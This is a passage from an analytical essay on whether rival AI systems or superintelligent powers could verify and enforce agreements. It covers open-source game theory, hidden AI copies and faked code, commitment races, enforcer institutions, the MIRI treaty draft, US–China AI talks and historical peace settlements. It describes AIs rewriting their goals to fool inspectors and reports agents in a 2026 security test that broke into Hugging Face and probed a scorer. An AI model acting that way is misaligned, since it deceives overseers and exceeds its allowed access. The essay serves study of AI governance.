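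Real programs have to limit how long they search for a proof, and the limit can change what they do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a wary program, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If the trusting program can check only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

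With a large enough limit, two wary programs cooperate with each other, whereas two trusting ones both defect. The trusting programs search for proofs of defection, and Löb's theorem leads them to one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a wary program meets a trusting one, the wary program defects and the trusting one cooperates, at least in the system of logic the paper uses. Designers who relied on intuition could easily have got all of these results wrong, even if they could read all the code.

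Reading code also worked badly in a 2013 tournament, where program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). However, the paper reports that language models cooperate conditionally once they can read a rival's policy.

### How much does a rival need to see?

Two powers would probably show each other only part of what they run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial access can be useless. Suppose each side can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. If neither side picks its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so both sides cheat.

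Testing a rival without seeing its code cannot prove what it will do, because a rival that passes a thousand tests can still behave differently in a situation the tests did not cover. Tests also deter cheating only if the rival cannot tell them from real situations.

Partial access helps if it reveals enough about how the rival will behave. In simulations with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a signal removed. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure they were facing a suitable partner, mutual defection was the only outcome if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be only 50 per cent sure could cooperate once the signal removed 14 per cent, or 7 per cent with a different kind of signal. Programs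 that had to be certain needed full transparency.

The exact thresholds mean little outside this small set of programs, and the sharp jump depends partly on how one treats some unresolved proofs. The signals in the model are also always honest, which is a more serious limitation because a rival power would try to control what the other side saw.

### Faked code and hidden copies

An AI could display harmless code and run something else. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by running both programs on a shared computer, which reads the same files it executes, but rival powers run their AIs on their own hardware. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that such schemes also struggle when an agent can change its code after inspection.

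Even an accurate display may be incomplete. An AI could open all its known data centres to inspectors while a copy of itself, not bound by the deal, ran somewhere else. It could also hide weapons, and deep cuts to declared forces would turn a small hidden reserve into a large advantage. Suppose A and B each have forces of 100, but A conceals 10 of them. If a treaty cuts declared forces to 20 each, A has 30 against B's 20.

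A merger is less vulnerable. If both sides hand over everything they have declared, the merged AI has 190 and would easily defeat the hidden 10 in an open fight. The hidden copy might still do damage, because A helped design the merged AI and could know its weaknesses.

Dai's jointly built successor also avoids the problem of faked code, because both sides could watch every step of its construction, test it in a sealed environment, and start it on hardware they had checked together.

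They could then transfer their resources to the new AI a little at a time, so that neither risked much by going first. If each started with 100 units and handed over 1 per step, the new AI would hold 68 after 34 steps, and each original AI would hold 66. From then on, neither original acting alone could defeat it through greater resources.

But joint construction guarantees only that both sides know how the new AI was made. If it is a neural network, its goals result from training, and neither side can easily determine them from the design. A partner with better engineers might also plant a flaw that the other misses.

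### The missing third party

With three or more powers, a power outside a deal could inspect both sides and report whether each was complying. It might not be neutral, since it could gain from weakening them both. If only two powers were left, there would be no third power to inspect them.

Rival AIs could jointly build an inspector, a small AI that examined each side's secrets, reported only whether it had found a violation, and then erased what it had seen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions committing to erase private information as one way an AI could become more trustworthy. An inspector would be simpler to check than a merged mind. But like the inspections Clifton describes, it could miss whatever a side held back, and someone would have to act on its reports.

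Cryptography is another possible substitute. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues point to decentralised systems that already coordinate software agents with money at stake. Such a system can hold a deposit and pay it out automatically if someone breaks the rules, but it cannot find a hidden data centre or stop a missile. It also depends on computers that no single party controls, which might not be available if two powers controlled nearly all the computers between them.

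### Can developers read an AI's goals today?

Developers can copy and compare a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the identical-copy test would work on current models. Copies with the same weights can still behave differently if they receive different instructions, so the test would have to compare those too. Proving how a model will behave is much harder. Duclaux and colleagues expect help from future work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal computations do, but they say much remains to be done to connect their toy programs with large neural networks.

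A model's written reasoning is easier to follow, but it does not settle what the model's goals are. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Duclaux and colleagues find it puzzling that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

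METR was reconstructing what had already happened, but a power deciding whether to disarm would need to predict what its rival would do next. The rival could also train its AI to write reassuring reasoning. This evidence is far weaker than the proofs that FairBot requires.

### The race to commit

Better inspection would help honest parties, but it would also help one party force a lopsided deal on another. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, A preferred any share above 60 per cent to war, and B any share above 20. Suppose A can read B's code and sees that B will accept anything better than war. A can then rewrite itself to reject any share below 79 per cent, show B the new code, and leave B with 21. If B had rewritten itself first to reject any share below 39 per cent, A would have had to settle for 61.

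In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this rewards agents for committing before they have thought carefully. The first to commit does not always win, because the outcome depends on who learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond. An AI might also find it much easier to commit than a person does, because it could alter its own code.

An AI could change its goals for the same reason. In the earlier merger example, the weaker AI gained by pretending that 65 per cent of the universe would satisfy it. Inspection would expose the lie. But if the AI rewrote its goals before the inspection so that 65 per cent did satisfy it, the inspectors would find nothing false, and the deal would still serve its original goal much better than an honest one. To prevent this, the parties would have to base the terms on what each AI wanted before it expected to merge, but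 old records of those goals may be easier to fake than a running program.

Both sides may also commit to incompatible demands before either has seen the other's, as in Clifton's example. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but use different formulas for a fair division. If A's formula gives it 70 per cent and B's counts any demand above 66 per cent as bullying, they could fight a war over 4 per cent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship.

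Several things might slow the race to commit. An AI has reason to learn more before it does anything irreversible, though Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit would still make it act too early. It also has reason to resist threats, because giving in to one can invite others, but this matters less when there are few rivals and a single defeat could be final. The parties might agree on a waiting period in which each could withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, but this would help only if both joined before committing to anything else.

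*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an AI could resist this pressure by not simulating its rival until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The paper now claims only that the proposal might prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly. That would help in cases such as a war over 4 per cent, but it would not stop either side from demanding too much.

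### Would AIs coordinate better than people?

Hanson found it implausible on its face that AI would be vastly better at coordination, and said he would stay sceptical until he heard good arguments for it. He had written earlier that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. For example, two rescue teams that both want to save everyone may search the same building while nobody searches the one next door.

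Dai found this puzzling, because he thought most coordination costs in the real world came from differences in values. He also replied more generally that biological evolution has produced only a small part of the range of possible minds, and that AI designers, or competition between AIs, will be able to produce far more of it. Some of those minds should be much better at coordinating than people, and since coordination is a large competitive advantage, designers and competition should favour them.

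One objection is that competition also rewards cheats, which benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. He expected superintelligent AIs to be better at cheating but also better at detecting it, so he saw no reason they would cheat each other more successfully than people do.

Dai's reply is convincing about which minds are possible, but less so about which ones will exist when the rivalry is decided. He conceded that designers might have to sacrifice coordination for something else they valued. Competition might also favour AIs that coordinate very well with their own kind but with nobody else, as the identical-copy program does. And if a leading AI could prepare a decisive attack in a hundred days, its rivals would have to negotiate with whatever means of proof they had by then.

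## What could hold a treaty between superintelligent powers together?

Powers that cannot prove what they will do might still keep an agreement if they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Each could threaten to retaliate against cheating, as nuclear states do now, or they could create an institution strong enough to enforce the terms on all of them.

### Enforcement by retaliation

In the disarmament deal from the prisoner's dilemma, mutual compliance is worth 2 to each power, cheating alone is worth 3, and mutual cheating is worth nothing. If the two powers choose again every month, each can threaten to stop complying for good once it catches the other cheating.

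Let *R* be a month's gain from mutual compliance, *T* the gain from cheating alone for a month, and *k* the number of months before the other side finds out. Let *δ* be the value of next month's gains relative to this month's, which is lower if a power is impatient or the relationship might end. Complying is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total, while a cheating power collects *T* for *k* months and nothing afterwards. Cheating does not pay as long as

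*δ*ᵏ ≥ 1 − *R*/*T*

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is one-third. If *δ* is 0.9, the treaty survives if detection takes ten months but fails if it takes eleven.

Superintelligence could raise *T*. If automated factories built weapons so quickly that a month of cheating was worth 12, the right-hand side would rise to 0.83, and the treaty would hold only if inspectors caught cheating within a month. AI could speed up the inspectors as well, so the treaty's survival depends on how much a power can gain before they catch it.

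A single false accusation would also end the treaty permanently. The powers could instead suspend it for a fixed period. When cheating gains 3, a one-month suspension is enough to deter it, because the cheating power gains an extra 1 now but loses 2 next month, which is worth 1.8 today. When cheating gains 12, the suspension has to last eight months. The faster the powers can arm, the longer they must spend in open rivalry after each false alarm.

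A decisive first strike would leave the victim unable to retaliate. At a *δ* of 0.9, permanent compliance is worth 20. If victory were worth 100 and a failed attack brought no loss, attacking would be better than complying whenever its chance of success was above 20 per cent. If the victim's surviving forces could do damage worth 50 after a failed attack, the attacker would need a chance above about 47 per cent. A treaty of this sort therefore depends on each side keeping weapons that the other cannot destroy in a first strike.

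The threat also weakens if both powers know when it will expire. Suppose B is growing so fast that A can no longer hurt it after a certain date. B will cheat after that date, so A has nothing to gain by complying in the month before, and B can work that out too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

### How much can inspectors safely see?

Shorter detection times require more inspection, and inspection can help an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that the other side learns how to defeat it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the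 Cold War.

The numbers above can illustrate this. Suppose strict inspections would expose cheating within a month but reveal so many weapon sites that a first strike had a 50 per cent chance of success. Looser inspections would keep that chance to 30 per cent but take four months to expose cheating. If a month of cheating is worth 12, strict inspections make an attack worthwhile and looser ones make cheating worthwhile, so no stable treaty is possible. If a month of cheating is worth only 3, the looser inspections are good enough for a stable treaty.

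The location of a large AI data centre may be hard to hide anyway, because of the building's size and electricity use. The more sensitive secrets are the software it runs and the flaws in that software. A jointly built AI inspector could ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, if both sides trusted it.

### Terms that change with relative strength

Even honest parties may want to renegotiate as their strength changes. In the earlier example, two states would each lose a tenth of the prize by fighting. A treaty giving A a permanent 70 per cent share would suit both while A's chance of winning a war was also 70 per cent. If that chance fell below 60 per cent, B could expect to get more from war than its 30 per cent share under the treaty.

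The treaty could instead give each side a share equal to its current chance of winning. B, the rising power, would never have a reason to attack, but A might, because the treaty guarantees that A's share will shrink as its chance of winning falls. In the eleven-period example, where A's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.4 after the first period, A would get 0.7 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.7 under this treaty and 6.6 from attacking immediately.

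They also reward each side for building up its strength, and require both to agree on how strong each one is. The parties could measure strength by electricity consumption, but a power with better software would get more out of the same electricity.

Slowing the change in strength would help more, since A had no reason to attack when B's rise took three periods. B would still get at least 4, compared with 2.2 from a war, so it would have good reason to accept limits on its growth. It would also have reason to evade those limits secretly once the danger of attack had passed.

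### An enforcer stronger than the parties

If a third party could force B to keep its promises, A could accept a fixed share and would not need to attack. The hard part is creating an enforcer that both sides trust.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "unification by treaty" to describe how rival powers could form a singleton by agreement. Besides the usual benefits of a singleton, they would have time to test new AI designs carefully. Powers with limited wants would have a particular reason to sign, because a guaranteed share of the universe would satisfy them, while fighting for all of it might leave them with nothing.

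Compliance is the main difficulty in Bostrom's account. Inspectors cost money and may steal secrets, and each side will suspect the other of keeping some weapons back.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how an institution run by AI might deal with this. It claims that if most of the world's economic and military powers set one up and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. The argument has three steps:

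1. The founders store the institution's goals digitally, for example in AI minds that can judge new situations. Error correction keeps the record accurate, and copies in many places protect it from accidents.
2. AI systems do all the work. If their goals might have drifted, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original AI, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks what to do.
3. The institution watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

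The paper claims that this would be possible but does not predict that anyone would do it. The second step requires solving the alignment problem. The third requires the institution to begin with uncontested military and economic dominance, so the powers would have to hand over most of their strength while they still distrusted one another. They might do this gradually, as with the jointly built successor in a merger.

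### When does the enforcer become a singleton?

Whether a treaty's enforcer would itself be a singleton depends on which groups of parties it could defeat. Suppose three powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and strengths add up. An enforcer with a strength of 20 would lose to any one of them, so it would need the others' help to punish a violation. An enforcer with a strength of 50 could defeat any single power, but the two weakest together would have 60 and could overthrow it. An enforcer with a strength above 100 could defeat all three at once and would clearly be a singleton.

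The middle option is attractive because no power could leave by itself, but any two could correct a disastrous mistake. However, it would be hard to maintain. If the powers doubled in strength while the enforcer stayed at 50, the largest would have 80 and could ignore it, so the treaty would have to give the enforcer a share of everyone's growth. Because any two powers could overthrow the enforcer, two could also conspire against the third.

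Founders who wanted an enforcer to remain correctable, however strong it was, could write an amendment procedure into its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. Its goal could also be to ensure that future decisions are democratic. In either case, the rule for making changes would be the part that lasted for millions of years.

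If two of the three powers could amend the treaty, they could order the enforcer to disarm the third. A unanimity rule would prevent that, but it would let any one power block the correction of an obvious error. Under any voting rule, the parties would have reason to bribe, threaten or manipulate the voters, and an AI good at persuasion might find that easier than defeating the enforcer.

### What if it misreads the terms?

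Suppose the treaty bans any device able to disable another party's forces, and a power builds a giant laser to deflect asteroids. An enforcer that applied the ban literally might destroy the laser or punish its builders, even though the treaty's founders never considered such a case.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving several copies of the original AI different briefings and letting them discuss the case, or taking a majority vote to cancel out random errors. If each of five copies had an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the original AI had misunderstood the treaty, every copy would misunderstand it in the same way and they would all vote for the same wrong answer.

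A cautious enforcer could avoid situations that its instructions did not clearly cover. In the extreme, according to the paper, it might halt progress in philosophy or technology to keep such situations from arising. That would be a large sacrifice to avoid unclear cases, and it could prevent the institution from leaving Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

An enforcer that no one can correct could make a drafting error permanent, so the founders would do well to give it narrow powers at first. It might begin by inspecting and reporting, with the parties deciding how to respond, and acquire its own forces only after it had interpreted the terms sensibly for some years. Until then, the treaty would still depend on retaliation.

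### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence from being developed prematurely. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition and form an Executive Council that can later admit other states.

The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴, so a new run on that scale would be illegal. People could keep using existing AI.

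Verification starts with the hardware, because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would move those chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Monitors would then check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

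The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The ban is necessary because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. If efficiency doubled every year, after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would accomplish as much as one of 3.2 × 10²⁵ does now. But researchers can have ideas without a data centre, so a violation might leave very little evidence.

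The threshold itself is also open to criticism. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that limits on computation, as governments were then using them, were likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Scher and colleagues agree that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, so they set the limit low. But a low limit is harder to police. A thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, so inspectors would have to find even fairly small hidden stocks of chips.

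Smuggling suggests how difficult that could be. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told a congressional hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But American officials currently have to track chips without China's help, and under the draft China would have agreed to help.

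Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry, and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. Verification might also leak sensitive information, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist.

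The coalition could act as an enforcer for most countries, imposing sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting a dangerous project. The draft relies on retaliation between the United States and China, since there would be no higher authority over either. Each would be deterred from cheating mainly by the prospect that the other would resume the race.

### What the United States and China have agreed

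Actual diplomacy is much more modest. The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both sides announced further talks on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them the AI Dialogue.

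Neither side would gain much by refusing to use the channel, except when an incident was embarrassing or revealed a secret capability. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He added that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The inspection trade-off therefore also applies to this channel, even though it involves no inspectors.

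In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

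The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what would count as a major action. An officer who approved every AI recommendation within a second might satisfy the pledge's wording. A rival could hardly distinguish this from real human control, so the threat of retaliation would do little to enforce the pledge.

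Both governments planned more talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, and officials expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In early December, Beijing warned against a "technological iron curtain". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's limited results might already be near the limit of what the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

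These commitments, like those in the MIRI draft, bind states, not AI systems. A government can carry them out only by controlling its developers, who must in turn control their models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July acted without orders from any government, and an incident channel would have let Washington warn Beijing about them but would not have restrained them. If AI systems became powers in their own right, they would not have signed these commitments, and states that could no longer control them could not keep the commitments on their behalf.

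## What made peace settlements between great powers last or collapse?

Great powers have tried both retaliation and joint institutions before, usually after a war that exhausted them all. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, they did not fight one another for almost forty years. After the First World War, peace lasted only twenty years. Great powers have not fought a general war since 1945, although Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

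### Three settlements compared

| | 1815 | 1919 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the loser | France kept roughly its borders of 1790, paid 700 million francs and was occupied for three years | Germany lost about a tenth of its people and all its colonies, and could keep only 100,000 soldiers | The victors occupied Germany and Japan and divided Germany, then rebuilt Japan and western Germany |
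| Match between terms and power | France remained one of five great powers | The limits were far below what Germany could support | The line across Europe ran close to where the armies had stopped |
| Enforcement | An alliance of Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia | Mainly France, after the United States withdrew | American and Soviet forces, later with nuclear weapons |
| Means of revision | Conferences of the great powers | A League of Nations article that never changed a treaty, and piecemeal concessions | Negotiation between the blocs, with four powers holding rights over Germany until 1990 |

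The victors of 1815 soon readmitted France to great-power diplomacy. In 1818 they withdrew their occupying army, two years early, once France had arranged to pay its war indemnity. They also admitted France to their meetings, which became the Concert of Europe. France had already shown that it could be a useful partner in January 1815, when Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with their recent enemy against Russia and Prussia during a quarrel over Poland and Saxony.

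The Concert could also change the settlement. The victors had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France, and in 1830 the Belgians revolted. The five powers met in London, recognised Belgium as a separate state and agreed to keep it neutral. Getting everyone to sign took until 1839, but the five powers did not go to war with one another over Belgium.

In 1919 Germany had more than 60 million people and France had about 39 million. Russia was in civil war and Austria-Hungary had broken up into small states. The peace disarmed Germany but left it potentially stronger, relative to its neighbours, than in 1914. Containing it would have taken a permanent coalition. Britain and the United States had promised to defend France, but the American Senate rejected the peace treaty and both promises lapsed. Allied arms inspectors left Germany in 1927 and the last occupying troops left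 in 1930. When Hitler sent soldiers into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, nobody forced them out.

Germany did win concessions. A conference in 1932 practically ended its reparations, but too late to save the elected governments that had asked for this. In 1938 Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, but by then its government wanted much more than a revised treaty.

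Harshness alone does not explain the failure, because Germany faced far harsher terms in 1945, when four foreign armies took over its government. The victors could enforce those terms, and the western victors then relaxed them while keeping troops in place. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, and West Germany began rearming in 1955 as a member of NATO, the American-led alliance.

The American and Soviet blocs had hardly any settlement at first. They came close to war over Berlin more than once, and no treaty settled Germany's status until 1990, when the two German states and the four occupying powers agreed on terms for reunification. Reunification was the largest revision of the post-war order up to then, and it happened without a war.

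### Institutions, rules or power?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2000) that a winner can make its advantage last by restraining itself. The winner is strongest just after the war, and the loser may recover. If the winner gives up some of what it could take now and ties itself to institutions in which weaker states have a say, those states have less reason to fear it or to abandon the settlement.

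An invented example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a winner and a loser share an income of 1 a year for thirty years. The winner can take 90 per cent for ten years, after which the loser will be strong enough to insist on 40 per cent. Dictating terms gives the winner 10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 = 21 and the loser 9. If joint institutions raised the income to 1.2 a year through trade, and the two split it 70–30 for all thirty years, the winner would get 25.2 and the loser 10.8.

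After ten years, though, the loser would receive 0.36 a year when it could get 0.4 by leaving. The arrangement lasts only if leaving would also cause it losses of more than 0.04 a year. Ikenberry expects these losses to grow as armies, firms and ministries organise themselves around the institutions. The gains from trade matter too, because without them a 70–30 split would give the two sides 21 and 9, the same as when the winner dictates.

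Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at binding themselves, because other states can watch how they make decisions and try to influence them. He uses this to explain why the institutions of 1945 went much further than those of 1815. The US Senate's rejection of the 1919 peace treaty is a problem for this argument, because an open political system also let a legislature cancel what a president had promised.

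The historian Paul Schroeder put more weight on how statesmen thought. In the eighteenth century, when one power gained territory, its neighbours expected compensation, usually taken from a weaker state. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795, until none of it was left. In *The Transformation of European Politics, 1763–1848* (1994), Schroeder argues that decades of war taught governments that these habits would ruin them all. By 1815 they had adopted different rules, under which they consulted one another before changing borders and did not humiliate another great power.

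Some of what the great powers did afterwards would have looked odd under the old rules, though self-interest may also help explain it. In 1849 Russia sent an army to put down a Hungarian revolt against Austria, then took it home without claiming any territory. But the tsar also feared that revolution would spread to his own Polish subjects. In 1831 the French king refused the Belgian throne on behalf of his son. That could count as restraint, but Britain had made clear it might fight to keep the son off the throne.

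Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, would say Britain's threat was what mattered. France alone could not defeat the coalition that had beaten Napoleon, and after 1945 neither superpower could expect to gain from attacking the other. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argues that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and do little to change how states behave.

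The timing of the Concert's breakdown supports Schroeder's explanation. Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea in 1854, well before Prussia united Germany and upset the balance. The ranking of the great powers had not changed dramatically since 1815, but most of the statesmen who made the settlement were dead or out of office. A realist could answer that the Ottoman Empire had grown weaker, which gave the great powers something new to fight over.

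The best explanation for the peace after 1945 probably differs from one relationship to another. NATO outlived the Soviet threat that had created it, as Ikenberry would expect. But the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war even though they shared few institutions that could bind either of them. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious reason, but it is hard to credit it with the whole peace, because the Soviet Union could not reliably strike back at American cities until the 1960s. John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that memories of the Second World War and satisfaction with its results would have prevented war even without nuclear weapons, though nobody can test this directly.

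### Counting the years of peace

Three settlements are too few to separate this many causes, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of ceasefires. They use survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment (Caplan 2017, *Why Peace endures*). It estimates a peace's hazard, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. With a hazard of 5 per cent a year, a peace has a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. Halving the hazard raises that to 60 per cent.

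In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner studied wars between states from 1816 to 1992. She compared three reasons why peace might fail: the war left issues unresolved, nobody enforced the terms, or one side came to think it could get better terms. Her main finding was that peace was more likely to break down when the former enemies' relative power changed after the settlement, which supports the third explanation.

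This fits interwar Germany, and bargaining theory predicts it when a settlement's terms stay fixed while the powers' relative strength shifts. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because a state that has already decided to fight usually builds up its forces first. Some changes in power may therefore be preparations for a war that had another cause.

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna examined 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War and found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from third parties, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted. Agreements might work by giving each side more to lose by attacking, reducing uncertainty about the other side's intentions, or stopping accidents from escalating.

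Israel and Syria illustrate both what she found and why it is hard to prove. Their 1949 armistice created demilitarised zones but left it unclear who controlled them, and the two sides clashed there repeatedly until the war of 1967. The agreement they signed in 1974 put UN troops in a buffer zone and limited the forces on either side of it, and the front stayed mostly quiet for decades. The second agreement was clearer and better monitored, but the quiet may also have lasted because Syria lost its most important ally in 1979, when Egypt made peace with Israel.

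Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that such provisions can help but argue they will often be inadequate if one side thinks another war would bring better terms. To test this, they looked at how each war had ended and found that ceasefires caused by third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires negotiated after wars with consistent battle outcomes were more likely to last than those where the fighting had left the right terms less obvious.

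Fearon's bargaining model suggests that when both sides are too confident of winning, no division may satisfy both. A run of defeats can lower the loser's estimate of its chances until a deal becomes possible. If outsiders stop the war before that happens, both sides sign while still expecting to do better if they fight again.

In 1956, the United States pressed Israel, Britain and France to stop their attack on Egypt. Israel withdrew from the Sinai and UN peacekeepers moved in. In 1967, Egypt told the peacekeepers to leave, and within weeks it was at war with Israel again. The peacekeepers may have kept the two apart for ten years, but they could stay only as long as Egypt agreed.

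### Replacing the loser's government

A victor might avoid these problems by choosing who governs the loser. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover every peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the victor imposed a new regime at the end of the war. This effect faded with time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement had almost no influence on how long peace lasted.

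That last result contradicts Fortna, perhaps partly because the two studies cover different wars. Lo and colleagues' longer period includes both world wars. Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally in 1945, so an elaborate ceasefire could have added little. Most of Fortna's wars ended with both governments still in place and able to fight again, and monitors and buffer zones are most useful in that situation. Her result is therefore a better guide to a treaty between surviving powers, while Lo and colleagues' main finding is about what happens after conquest.

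Drawing on the study by Lo and colleagues, an article in E-International Relations concludes that imposing a regime sustains peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers. It cites Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945. All three also had American protection and access to American markets, and faced a common Soviet threat, so the new regimes were only part of what changed.

Downes and O'Rourke are more pessimistic in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*. They find that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them. In the Congo, one of their cases, Rwanda and Uganda helped put Laurent Kabila in power in 1997, but by the following year they were backing a rebellion against him. Kabila turned on the two governments because he needed support at home, where depending on foreign soldiers made him unpopular.

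These findings can both be true, because a defeated country may be unable to start another war and still be on bad terms with the victor. Imposed regime change also greatly increases the risk of civil war, and democracies imposed from abroad have tended to fail, according to a contribution to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security. The lasting peace with imposed democracies therefore depends on establishing a democracy that survives, which victors cannot count on doing.

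### Do strong agreements go to the hard cases?

None of these researchers could assign treaties to wars at random. If the enemies who trust each other least ask for the most guarantees, strong agreements will appear in the cases most likely to fail and will look less effective than they are.

Suppose 50 of 100 ceasefires are easy cases, with a 10 per cent chance of another war within ten years, and 50 are hard cases, with a 60 per cent chance. A strong agreement halves the risk in either group. If 40 of the hard cases and 10 of the easy ones get strong agreements, those agreements will appear to increase the risk of war, because 25 per cent of the ceasefires with them fail, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

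The bias can also make strong agreements look more effective than they are. Suppose they have no effect, but the warring sides sign them in 40 of the easy cases and only 10 of the hard ones. Then 20 per cent of the ceasefires with strong agreements fail, compared with 50 per cent of those without. Fortna set out to answer this objection, that agreements merely reflect how likely peace already was.

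She dealt with it by controlling for the decisiveness of the victory, the cost of the war, the two sides' relative capabilities and other influences on the prospects for peace. In effect, she compared ceasefires that looked equally difficult. These controls remove only the differences she could measure. Two governments may, for example, sign a strong agreement because they have already privately decided to stop fighting.

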